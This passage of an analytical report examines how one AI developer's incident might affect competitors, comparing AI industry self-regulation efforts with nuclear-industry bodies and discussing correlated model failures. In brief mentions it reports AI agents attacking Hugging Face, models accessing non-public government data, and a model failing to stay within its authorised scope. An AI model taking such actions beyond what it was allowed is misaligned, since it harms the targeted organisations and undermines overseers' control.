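Whether OpenAI took reasonable care depends on its own precautions, even if Pusateri is right that every major developer has found its models misbehaving. Two companies can run equally dangerous tests while only one isolates and monitors them properly. In its lawsuit, California alleges that OpenAI knew its test environment was flawed, ignored warnings and misled the public. OpenAI says that since the attack it has published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards.

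The federal government's approach also tended to limit the consequences of an incident to the company responsible. The Trump administration has declined to pursue large-scale regulation of AI because it fears losing ground to China. President Trump said he would "only encourage AI" and that the Justice Department and other law enforcement agencies could rein companies in if necessary. An agency normally has to show what a company did before punishing it under existing law, whereas a moratorium like the one on deepwater drilling needs no such proof and stops careful and careless companies alike. AI developers therefore had less to fear from a competitor's accident in 2026 than oil companies did in 2010.

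### What customers and investors did

Anthropic's sales show no sign that the Hugging Face attack frightened customers away from AI in general. Its revenue from July to September was $16.96 billion, 47% more than in the previous three months, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Revenue for the first nine months of the year was $33.24 billion, up from $2.5 billion in the same months of 2025.

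These figures suggest that Anthropic's growth slowed after the attack. They imply that revenue rose by more than 140% in the second quarter, from about $4.7 billion to $11.5 billion, compared with 47% in the next. But few companies could more than double their sales every quarter, and in dollars the quarterly increase fell only from about $6.8 billion to $5.4 billion. Anthropic may have won customers who left OpenAI, lost others because of its own incidents, or run short of computing power to sell. Total revenue does not separate these effects.

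Anthropic's public share sale in November is a more precise test because two lawsuits were filed during it. On 10 November the company expected to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. The nonprofits sued it and four other developers on 12 November, and California sued OpenAI on 16 November. On 18 November Anthropic sold more shares than planned, about 980 million, at a higher price of $83 each. Not counting the extra shares that underwriters can choose to buy, it raised $81.3 billion, the most in any initial public offering.

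Investors evidently did not expect the two lawsuits to do Anthropic much harm. They may have thought California's lawsuit would help it, because a court order could slow down OpenAI, a major competitor. The price could have risen for other reasons, and a company and its bankers can set a low initial range to attract buyers. Still, the increase is hard to reconcile with a large new fear of industry-wide rules.

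The shares opened at $111.50 the next day but closed at just over $97. That was 17% above the offer price, on a day when US share indexes fell to seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

Anthropic's share price provides some evidence on the other side. At $83 a share, the company was worth about $1.5 trillion, including shares it might still have to issue, compared with the $2 trillion people had been discussing in early October. In the weeks between, the public learned of the false report to the Philadelphia police and the FTC issued its subpoenas. But *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) attributes the weaker market for AI shares to worries about capital spending, weaker demand and investors' impatience for returns. Anthropic was particularly exposed to these worries because it had committed to about $895 billion of purchases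 and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Investors could therefore have valued the company lower for reasons unrelated to safety.

AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and the chipmaker TSMC, which all know the industry closely, also bought $26 billion of Anthropic shares in a private sale alongside the public one. Alphabet owns Google, whose AI models compete with Anthropic's, and Microsoft is a partner of OpenAI. Several of these investors supply Anthropic's chips or computing power and profit when it grows, so their investment is not impartial evidence of confidence in the company.

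Such investments also expose developers to losses from a competitor's accident even if their own reputations are unharmed. Google and Amazon each held a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion at the offer price. If an accident cut Anthropic's value by 10%, each would lose more than $10 billion. Google might win some of Anthropic's customers, but probably not enough to offset that loss in the short run. American reactor owners have a comparable interest in each other's safety because the law makes them share the cost of a large accident. Among AI developers, only those that own part of a competitor have this interest.

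### How a spillover would show itself

In the filing for its share sale, Anthropic warned investors that even if its own models caused no harm, "a significant safety incident involving any frontier AI" could damage the whole industry's reputation, provoke a public backlash and bring sweeping regulation. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes the passage. The Amoco executive expressed the same fear after the *Exxon Valdez* spill. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic also warned that the rest of the industry might not adopt safety measures like its own, so its own caution might not be enough to protect it.

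Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings at the University of Florida, noted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies going public commonly list a wide range of risks. Anthropic's warning shows that the company considered a spillover possible, but not that one had happened or how likely the company thought it was.

Convincing evidence that one developer's accident harmed another would have to involve a developer with no comparable incident of its own. After the accident, that developer would have to lose sales, pay more for capital or insurance, or face new legal restrictions, and these losses would have to exceed what it gained by winning the other company's customers. Anthropic is a poor test because it had its own incidents. The nonprofits' lawsuit is a better one because a court could restrict all five developers without finding that each had lost control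 of a model. But the complaint rests partly on warnings the companies' leaders gave long before July, so any restrictions would not be entirely due to the Hugging Face attack.

An event study would be a difficult alternative. In July neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had publicly traded shares, and Alphabet and Meta, which did, earn most of their money from advertising. Suppose that a tenth of such a company's value depended on its frontier AI business, and that the news cut this part by 4%, about as much as utilities lost in the five weeks after Three Mile Island. The company's shares would fall by only 0.4%, which a researcher with a single event could not distinguish from an ordinary day's movement. Barnett and King could detect small losses because they had 92 accidents.

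Researchers have had a better company to study since 19 November, when Anthropic's shares began trading. Nearly all its business is AI, so its share price should respond more strongly if OpenAI has another serious accident. To measure this, researchers would first need some months of ordinary prices, and they would have to exclude accidents that coincided with news about Anthropic's own models.

One company's accident could also raise the others' insurance premiums. After Deepwater Horizon, insurers charged more to cover rigs that had nothing to do with BP. AI developers may have difficulty buying enough cover at any price. According to the nonprofits' complaint, Anthropic said in its amended filing that a catastrophic AI incident might cause more harm than the whole insurance industry could underwrite. If insurers will not cover the largest risks, they cannot use premiums for those risks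 to reward a safe industry or penalise a dangerous one.

### A comparison with Three Mile Island

The Hugging Face attack resembled the Three Mile Island accident in some ways. Neither physically injured anyone, but both showed that experts had less control over their technology than the public had assumed. Both also had precedents. Valves like the one that failed at Three Mile Island had failed before, and California alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June 2026. The news reports about Australia that the nonprofits cite date from 23 September, so OpenAI's competitors could not have learned from that incident before the Hugging Face attack in July unless OpenAI had told them privately.

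Three Mile Island and the attack on Hugging Face had very different consequences for competitors. Within a year of the accident, nuclear development had stalled, other utilities' shares had fallen and a presidential commission had called for stricter regulation. Four months after the attack, the federal government had not introduced comparable rules for AI, and investors had just paid $81.3 billion for shares in one of OpenAI's main competitors. Customers who distrusted OpenAI could switch to another developer, while a utility's customers in 1979 usually could not change suppliers.

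The scale of the damage probably explains part of the difference. Three Mile Island destroyed a reactor and forced officials to consider what a larger release of radiation would do to the people nearby, while Hugging Face lost control of five datasets. Chemical companies also had accidents before Bhopal, which seem to have done little harm to their competitors. Investors' confidence in November 2026 is therefore weak evidence of how they would react to an AI accident that killed people.

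## What AI developers have built together, compared with INPO

Utilities founded INPO nine months after the Three Mile Island accident, whereas the leading AI developers organised themselves well before the attack on Hugging Face. In 2023 Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum to work on the safety of the most capable models and on common standards for them. By April 2026 every major developer except Elon Musk's xAI belonged to it, according to the Lawfare article *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas 2026). The Forum coordinates how its members manage risks, but it cannot make a company join, and no government agency supervises it.

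### From a forum to a planned authority

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed something much stronger. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, describes a plan in which developers would submit each new model to an American standards body up to thirty days before release, and the body would test it for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Developers would take part voluntarily at first, but once the process had been shown to work, they could not release a model in the United States without going through it. OpenAI announced its agents' attack on Hugging Face a week after the proposal, so blame for that attack almost certainly did not prompt it, though the blame may have increased support for it.

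Hassabis's model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) explains that FINRA is a private non-profit funded by its members' fees. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it. According to Thomas, a brokerage firm must belong to FINRA to trade securities, and FINRA can fine, suspend or permanently bar it. The SEC can reject FINRA's rules and requires most of its directors to be independent of the industry. A broker therefore has even less chance of escaping FINRA than a utility has of escaping INPO.

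Three days after Hassabis published his plan, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar one. Officials drafted an executive order, but it stalled. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, writes that the order did not win enough support inside the administration. 李 gives a fuller account in Chinese, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, and attributes the stall to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government went further.

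OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were already talking when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on 12 September calling for the industry to slow down, according to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*. Amodei wanted outside evaluators to work permanently inside each company, developers to coordinate their pace, and governments to cooperate across borders. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with the other two companies on a body based on Hassabis's idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

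The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported later that month that the companies planned to proceed without government oversight. They have provisionally named the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, specify how developers should keep their existing promises, and certify outside auditors. According to 李, the working group had not decided whether the authority should also test models itself.

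Accounts differ slightly on how far the companies had got. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) says they had approached Sriram Krishnan, a former White House adviser, to be chief executive, and contacted Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden. 李 names both but adds that the companies had not yet formally approached everyone on their list. At the end of September the authority was still a plan, and the companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

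On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and courts cannot enforce it. The companies agreed to police themselves but not one another, so Meta could sign it and still object to coordination across the industry.

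The latest joint statement came from a remote meeting that President Emmanuel Macron of France organised on 9 November. The companies that signed it, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere, promised to allow some independent testing of their models, give early warning of serious incidents and shut systems down when things go wrong. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) counts seven companies and BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* counts ten, perhaps because the statement stayed open to new signatures. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments had not signed when BetaKit reported.

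One Paris commitment could make developers easier to tell apart. The signatories said they would work towards a public collection of risk assessments in a standard format, so that people can compare models, according to Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*. A common format would remove the difficulty that Lenox saw in one company publishing its data alone. But the collection would exclude information that the companies consider sensitive, and the French announcement gave no timetable or penalties. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the text but it would never work without regulators to follow it up.

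None of these groups includes all the major developers. xAI signed the accord but had not joined the Forum. Google is helping to plan the authority but did not sign in Paris.

### What companies have done alone

The most costly precautions of 2026 came from individual companies. In September OpenAI paused the training of its latest models, the Associated Press reported. According to Reuters, it also shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. These steps may well have reduced risk more than anything the Forum has done. But they bind only OpenAI, which has had incidents of its own and can reverse the steps when it chooses. In the twenty-firm example, a firm that would lose enough from its own disaster takes precautions without any pact.

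A company finds it harder to keep a costly promise when the danger is less immediate. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic dropped a safety guarantee for new models, saying that it made little sense to bind itself alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". Thomas quotes this remark and adds that OpenAI had responded to the same competitive pressure by cutting the time it spent on safety tests before release. Both companies behaved like the firm in the example, which would have to spend 2 to save itself 1.

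Amodei's embedded evaluators fall between the two kinds of step. He committed Anthropic alone to giving outside evaluators "permanent, employee-level access", in the words of a post that ETV Bharat reproduces. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match this, and in November it made agreements with four outside evaluators. If other developers follow, the practice could spread through the industry without a formal pact. But without one, no developer could hold another to the practice, and the first to come under commercial pressure could withdraw.

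### How the efforts compare

Utilities could hardly give up their membership in INPO, which ran long inspections, let rival utilities see each other's grades, and had the backing of an insurer and a regulator. The table compares the AI efforts with INPO on these features.

| Effort | Who takes part | Who looks inside the company | What a poor performer faces | Government role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
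| Frontier Model Forum | Most major developers, by choice | Nobody on the Forum's behalf | No formal penalty | None |
| Standards Authority (planned) | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, with wider membership undecided | Certified auditors, and possibly the authority itself | Not yet announced | None planned |
| White House Accord | Six companies, by choice | An external auditor | No legal penalty | The White House sponsors it |
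| Paris statement | Seven or ten companies, by choice | Independent testers, to some extent | No penalty announced | Several governments signed |
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic, with a similar pledge from OpenAI | Outside evaluators, permanently | No penalty announced | None |

The embedded evaluators could inspect companies more closely than INPO inspects plants. An INPO team spends about two weeks at a plant every two years, and the plant can prepare for the visit. An evaluator with an employee's access could see how a company handles warnings on an ordinary day, which is closer to what the NRC's resident inspectors do at American reactors. This access matters because the tests are weak. Nguyen and colleagues say there is no settled science of assessing frontier models. Models soon get top marks on the standard tests, and a certificate means little if the system changes after the test.

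They therefore recommend certifying companies' processes and monitoring continuously, instead of relying on single test results. In the chemical industry, outside audits of Responsible Care members had no detectable effect on emissions, which is a reason to be cautious about certifying processes. INPO's inspectors also judge whether people do the work well. An embedded evaluator would need the same freedom to say that a company is dangerous even though it follows its own procedures.

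As described in September, the planned authority would resemble the oil industry's Center for Offshore Safety more than INPO. The Center also accredits auditors and leaves the inspections to them. That could change if the working group decides to test models directly. It would also help to know who picks the auditor. Nguyen and colleagues compare industry-funded evaluation to the credit-rating agencies, which were paid by the companies they rated and lost the public's trust in 2008. The conflict of interest is worst when a company can switch to a more generous rater. INPO is funded entirely by its members, yet it was able to give Peach Bottom its lowest grade, partly because Philadelphia Electric couldn't hire a different organization to do INPO's job.

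Developers may soon have several sets of standards to choose from. OpenAI also supports the Appia Foundation, which plans to turn international standards into criteria that third parties can check, according to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*. This may simply produce a common technical language, but if each developer can choose its own standard and checker, the least demanding standards and checkers will attract the companies that most need checking.

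### Why rivals don't inspect each other

None of the AI efforts has competitors help inspect one another, as INPO does. The obvious reason is commercial secrecy. A Google engineer who spent two weeks inside Anthropic would learn things about training models that Google would pay a great deal to know. Oil companies had the same worry about their drilling methods. Thomas suggests a more limited arrangement, in which developers lend safety staff to the committees that write the audit rules.

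Outside evaluators avoid this problem but have less at stake. When a utility employee inspects another company's reactor, an accident there could ruin the inspector's own employer. An evaluator at a research organisation may be just as conscientious, but the organisation does not lose customers when an AI developer has a disaster.

INPO's annual meeting, where chief executives see every plant's grade, would be harder still to copy. Michael Morris of American Electric Power told Claims Journal, "When the CEO of INPO calls you, you call him back immediately." A meeting of AI chief executives would be small enough for everyone to know each other. But unlike the utilities that founded INPO, AI developers compete for customers. If OpenAI got a bad grade, it would have good reason to fear that the grade would leak to its customers, and Google might prefer such a leak to seeing OpenAI improve.

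Inspecting AI developers also carries a security risk that nuclear inspectors hardly face. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a body with early access to every developer's models would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies, and that its findings might be national security secrets. They propose separate levels of disclosure, with public ratings, confidential findings for the developer and classified details of dangerous abilities. The public would then see more than INPO shows it, but other developers might see less than INPO shows other nuclear operators.

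### No insurer and no strong regulator

INPO's sanctions depended partly on other organisations. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) stresses INPO's close link with the mutual insurer NEIL. AI developers have no counterpart to NEIL, though the paper argues that a rare, heavily publicised disaster would threaten their shared reputation, much as one would in nuclear power.

Thomas doubts that insurers could do the job. He notes that private insurers offer only $500 million of liability cover for a nuclear site, while a single airliner carries between $750 million and $2 billion. He describes the next layer of nuclear cover as the government's, but reactor owners pay for it. A similar scheme for AI, in which developers shared liability for one another's disasters, might slow the race between them. Thomas objects that developers would negotiate its terms in private, without public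 scrutiny.

Insurers might still get companies to take simple precautions. According to Thomas, cybersecurity insurers failed for decades before reducing their customers' risk by requiring familiar measures such as prompt software updates. An AI insurer could likewise require a developer to properly isolate its test systems from the internet, without having to understand much about the model.

The federal government was poorly placed to do for AI what the NRC did for nuclear power. The director of its testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, resigned in July after only three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). People in the industry told reporters that the center lacked the money and expertise to examine the newest models. Nguyen and colleagues add that outside evaluators need the company's agreement to get access to each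 new release. In October Trump put Jay Clayton in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn't leave workers behind* describes his task as planning how the country should respond to threats that advanced AI makes possible, which is a different job from inspecting AI companies.

The order of events also differs from 1979, when the Kemeny Commission told utilities to police themselves and called for a stricter regulator at the same time. In 2026 the White House told developers to agree first and left open what the government would do afterwards. A developer that disliked the planned authority's verdict would have to consider the FTC and state attorneys general, but they usually act after something has gone wrong, and a private authority could not count on them to back its judgement.

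### Who is outside

Meta is the most important company outside the planned authority. According to ETV Bharat, Zuckerberg argues that each company should take responsibility for its own products and that no public or private body should govern them all. Even if he is sincere, Meta could gain as a free rider by releasing its models without waiting for anyone. Its competitors would notice, because a thirty-day review puts a developer at little disadvantage if every rival waits as long, but at a much greater one if any rival does not.

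李 reports that the first round of evaluations would probably also leave out Meta and many developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. The authority's standards could apply to these developers later if their models passed a capability threshold set by the authority, 李 reports. This is a sensible way to avoid burdening small companies whose models pose little danger. But New York's trust companies also began as a minor exception and grew into a danger to the clearing house's members.

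Open-weight models also weaken the most obvious sanction, which is ordering a developer to switch off a dangerous model. An authority with enough power could do this to OpenAI, because customers use its models on computers that OpenAI or its partners control. It could not recall a model that thousands of people had already downloaded. A check before release is almost the only effective one for developers of open-weight models, but the first round would leave them out. An American body could reach developers abroad only through a condition on selling in the United States, which would require the government's help.

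### Antitrust and the charge of a cartel

Antitrust law is the main legal obstacle to joint action. It generally lets American companies agree on technical standards, but it was written partly to stop competitors from agreeing to limit what they sell. A shared test for dangerous abilities is therefore fairly easy to defend, since each developer can release whatever passes. Coordinating the pace of development, as Amodei has called for, is much riskier. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to delay better models, customers would wait longer for them, and a court might not accept safety as an excuse. According to Thomas, FINRA can set common standards for competitors without this risk because Congress wrote the arrangement into law. A purely private authority would lack that protection.

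Aidan Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, has accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He agrees that AI needs guardrails, but wrote in a blog post quoted by The Straits Times that "the dispute is over who writes them." Cohere signed the Paris statement two months later, so he seems to object to a body designed by three competitors rather than to common commitments in general.

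The history of FINRA gives him some support. In 1994 researchers found that dealers on the Nasdaq stock market avoided quoting prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide at investors' expense. FINRA's predecessor, which ran the market and was the dealers' own regulator, had not stopped this. Thomas cites it as one of the scandals that led the SEC to demand more varied boards, with seats for the public.

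Thomas thinks AI incumbents have less to gain from burdensome rules than stockbrokers do, because anyone who trains a frontier model already spends billions on computing. A rough calculation supports his point about cost. If a dozen developers split INPO's 2010 budget of $99 million equally, each would pay about $8 million, or about $108 million for a budget the size of FINRA's $1.3 billion. By comparison, Anthropic took in nearly $17 billion in a single quarter of 2026.

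But a rule can exclude some competitors while costing others little. If the authority said that a developer must be able to withdraw any model after release, Google could comply cheaply and no open-weight developer could comply. Such a rule might be justified on safety grounds, but it would also remove cheap competition for the companies that wrote it. Outsiders could not easily tell which reason had counted for more, which is a good argument for giving someone other than those companies a say in the rules.

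### The case for a supervised self-regulator

Thomas would have Congress create a supervising agency and require every developer above certain thresholds to join a self-regulator. The thresholds might depend on computing power, revenue and research spending. The Frontier Model Forum would become the self-regulator. Its board would have a seat for each member, plus independent directors. The agency would have the final say over the Forum's rules and penalties.

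In his example, a new model scores above a set level on a test of whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. The developer would have to run further tests and submit the results before release. If it released the model anyway, the Forum could suspend the model and fine the developer, and the agency could go to court if the Forum did nothing. Minor changes to the tests would take effect at once, though the agency could reverse them later, so the rules could change faster than a law. Every developer would face the same delay, so none would fall behind the others by being careful.

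This design would provide much of what the planned authority lacks, particularly compulsory membership and backing from a regulator. It would not by itself give developers the sense of shared danger that INPO's members have, but they would need it less, because a brokerage obeys FINRA whether or not it cares what happens to other brokerages.

Thomas also discusses a rival proposal that would deliberately create shared danger. The government would certify private governing bodies and protect their members from some lawsuits. If one member's safety lapse led the government to withdraw a body's certificate, all its members would lose their protection. Like the law that makes reactor owners pay for each other's accidents, this would give careful companies a direct reason to keep careless ones out or make them improve. Thomas objects that some of these bodies would have only a few members, which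 would weaken peer pressure. He would set a minimum size, which he argues would make the proposal nearly the same as his own.

Others would give the industry less power than Thomas does. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that developers' expertise should inform the rules but that government must set them, because companies that might benefit from weak oversight should not write the rules that bind them. Nguyen and colleagues would spend the industry's money on shared testing equipment and none of it on setting standards. They would also make developers commit funding and model access together for several years, so that a company could not quietly withdraw either after an unwelcome finding.

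Public funding does not guarantee accurate judgement, since the NRC misjudged Davis-Besse just as INPO did. Independence from the industry would probably improve a standards body's reputation more reliably than it would improve its judgement, at least while most people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them.

Research on other industries does not settle how much can be left to voluntary effort. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025), an Oxford study, draws four lessons from aviation and four from nuclear power, and uses them to develop five recommendations for industry groups such as the Frontier Model Forum and two for national regulators. It concludes that voluntary initiatives can serve an important function in AI, partly because companies have the expertise and the money. However, the two industries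 chosen were ones in which such groups had been key to improving safety, and both have strong regulators. A study of chemical makers and New York banks would have been less encouraging. RAND, an American research organisation, included chemicals and health care as well as nuclear power when it looked for ways to make AI companies follow security standards, and it listed enforcement among the four things a successful system needs.

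Thomas argued in April that a supervised self-regulator was the most politically viable route to regulation, because it offered safety advocates binding rules and companies a part in writing them. By September the White House had let its draft order stall, Congress was making little progress before the midterm elections, and the three developers were planning to start without a supervisor. One person who had been involved in the Forum's work was unimpressed, telling The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes answer worries about a risk by setting up another organisation.

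## When the same AI failure hits every competitor at once

In most of the accidents described so far, one firm failed and its competitors suffered because of how customers, investors and governments reacted. An AI failure can hit competitors more directly. If twenty insurers use the same company's model to handle claims and a bad update breaks it, all twenty stop paying claims at once. This is a common-mode failure, in which one fault affects many firms at the same time because they rely on the same component, supplier or model. Five oil companies had this kind of weakness in 2010, because one contractor had written all their spill plans.

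A firm has less reason to guard against a failure that also strikes its competitors. Its customers have no better firm to switch to, and its managers look no worse than those at other firms. Peer inspection would not help much, since the fault lies with a supplier that none of the firms runs.

### Failing in company

The best-known description of this attitude comes from the economist John Maynard Keynes, in *The Consequences to the Banks of the Collapse of Money Values* (1931), written during that year's banking crisis. Banks then usually lent 20 to 30% less than the value of a borrower's security, and thought a 50% margin highly conservative. Keynes pointed out that in most countries share prices had fallen by 40 to 50%, and that many important commodities had fallen as far, so banks that had followed the same convention were in danger together. He wrote that a "sound" banker does not foresee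 danger and avoid it but, when he is ruined, is "ruined in a conventional and orthodox way along with his ...", so that nobody can really blame him.

Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that such a banker may be acting rationally. In their model, managers want future employers to think them able. According to Moreno de Barreda (2011), in *Reputational Herding*, the key assumption is that able managers all see part of the same truth, while poor ones see unrelated noise. Employers therefore treat agreement between managers as a sign of ability. Suppose a manager privately doubts an investment that a rival has just made. If he copies the rival and loses money, employers may decide that both were able but unlucky, whereas if he loses money going his own way, he looks like a poor manager. He may therefore ignore what he knows and copy the rival, which helps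 his career but is bad for society. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment also titled *Herd Behavior and Investment*, argued that managers would herd in almost all cases even without this assumption.

An executive buying an AI model may face a similar choice. If she buys the one her competitors use and it fails, she can point to them, but she will have to explain choosing an obscure one. The theory is about investments, though, and may not hold as strongly for software.

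Governments may also be more forgiving when many firms fail at once. Acharya and Yorulmazer (2007), in *Too many to fail*, modelled two banks that each choose an industry to lend to. If one bank fails, the other can buy it cheaply. If both fail, no healthy bank is left to buy them, and the regulator may find it cheaper to rescue them than to sell them to outsiders who would run them worse. Banks that expect a rescue therefore have a reason to lend to the same industry. Suppose each industry has an independent 10% chance of collapse, which would take down any bank lending to it. Each bank's risk of failure is 10% whichever industry it chooses, but the chance that both fail together rises from 1% if they lend to different industries to 10% if they lend to the same one. The regulator would like to discourage this by promising never to rescue any bank, but the banks would not believe the promise.

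In a version of the model with one large bank and one small one, the large bank prefers to be different, because it can buy the small bank if the small bank fails. The small bank cannot buy the large one, so it copies it instead. Acharya and Yorulmazer cite research on American banks which found that regional banks followed 24 large banks in lending to less-developed countries before the debt crisis of 1982–84.

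They consider this kind of herding more specific to banking than herding caused by managers' concern for their reputations, because it depends on public money. A government might not rescue insurers whose AI model had failed. But if every insurer had missed a deadline, it might extend the deadline or waive the fine, which would make insurers less cautious in the same way.

### Twenty firms and one model

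Another example with invented numbers shows how much this forgiveness matters. Suppose twenty firms rely on one AI model, which has a 1% chance each year of failing everywhere. Each firm can spend 2 a year to keep enough trained staff to take over. Without them, a failure costs the firm 100. If most of the firms fail, public anger costs every firm another 150, including any that kept working. The table gives one firm's expected cost per year.

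| Situation | Backup staff | Its own failure | Public anger | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No firm keeps backup staff | 0 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| This firm alone keeps them | 2.0 | 0 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| All twenty keep them | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| The other nineteen keep them and this firm does not | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |

A firm that acts alone spends 2 to cut its expected losses by 1, because the other nineteen still fail and the public is still angry. If all twenty act, each spends 2 to cut its expected losses by 2.5, so a joint rule benefits each of them. The rule still needs a sanction, as it did when accidents happened independently, because a firm that drops its staff while the others keep theirs saves 2 and adds only 1 to its expected losses.

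Now suppose that when every firm has failed, people blame the managers for only 10 of the 100 that each firm lost. The shareholders still lose the full amount, but the managers now count a joint failure as a loss of 160 instead of 250. A joint rule then saves them an expected 1.6 a year and costs 2, so they will reject it even though it would benefit their shareholders. If the industry had such a rule anyway, a firm that cheated would still gain 1 a year. Its managers would take the full blame for failing alone, but a 1% chance of losing 100 is an expected loss of 1, and the firm would save the 2 it spends on staff.

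A smaller pact might hold without a sanction. If the public gets angry only when more than half the firms fail, ten prepared firms are just enough to prevent it. A member that left would raise the number of failures to eleven, so it would save 2 and lose 2.5. Forgiveness would undermine this pact too, because managers who leave would expect to lose only 1.6, less than the 2 they save. The public has no exact threshold, but a company large enough to cause an outcry by failing alone has a similar reason to prepare.

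The example leaves out what a firm might gain by staying open while its competitors are closed. If that gain were worth more than 100, the firm would keep backup staff without any pact. This is most likely where customers can switch quickly and the firm has room for them, unlike an airline whose planes are full. A firm that failed alone could also lose customers to competitors that were still operating. If that raised its total loss above 200, it would no longer gain by cheating.

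Firms could also avoid failing together by using different models, but only if those models fail independently. If they did, and each firm had its own model with the same 1% chance of failure, the chance that most firms would fail at once would be practically zero. Each firm would save the 1.5 a year that public anger costs without employing anyone.

### How alike AI errors are

Language models make the same mistakes much more often than they would by chance. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. On one, which covered 71 models and about 14,000 questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked at random among the three wrong answers. On the other,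 which covered 349 models and offered more answers to choose from, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance.

These baselines probably exaggerate how alike the models are, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Two students who had never met would also agree on more than a third of the questions they both got wrong. And if the answer key is wrong, two good models will give the same correct answer, which the researchers will count as a shared error. But tempting answers do not easily explain why a model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions both got wrong.

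More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. On the smaller leaderboard, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on their errors about 13 percentage points more often than an average pair. Coming from the same company added only about 2 points. On the larger leaderboard, the same calculation gives about 5 points for accuracy and nearly 7 for a shared company, so buying from different suppliers would do more to reduce shared errors among those models.

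*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), a newer study of AI agents trading in financial markets, found that a shared supplier did not predict the harmful kind of correlation. Two highly capable models from different companies were more alike than two weak ones from the same company. The study concludes that deploying models from more providers does not address the main cause of correlated failures, but leaves open whether this is also true outside finance.

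Firms that want a backup need to know how often models fail on the same task, which agreement on wrong answers does not show. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), Nogueira and colleagues gave 224 programming problems to twelve models and found that programs from different models failed the same tests far more often than they would have if failures were independent. Having five programs vote improved reliability less than half as much as it would have with independent failures. If each program were wrong 10% of the time, a majority of five independent programs would be wrong about 0.9% of the time. With less than half that improvement, the majority would still be wrong more than 5% of the time. A second model is therefore a useful backup, but much less useful than a buyer might assume.

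Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring by up to twenty firms, each of which interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model rated highest. If all the firms used the same model, 75% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. If twenty firms each chose applicants at random, only 0.3% would get none. When each firm used a model picked at random from those available, about 20% got none. Using a variety of models therefore left far fewer applicants without an interview than using a single model, though some of the 20% may have been unsuitable for the job.

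Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that people worry too much about everyone using the same algorithm. They doubt that this makes any one person more likely to be shut out everywhere, and think the remaining objections have some force but are not decisive. Raghavan helped start the debate in 2021, when he and Jon Kleinberg showed that a shared algorithm can leave everyone worse off even if it is better than every alternative. The 2026 article mainly concerns decisions about individuals, such as hiring and lending, rather than faults that stop a whole industry working.

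Markets may correct some herding among AI systems, though the systems may be slow to diverge. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) describes experiments in which people made more varied choices when the rewards favoured it, while language models' choices stayed as similar as before. In the paper's own simulation of a freight market, AI agents at first crowded towards the same choices. Whether they kept doing so depended on the market's institutions, because prices, capacity and ratings changed in response to the crowding.

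### The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

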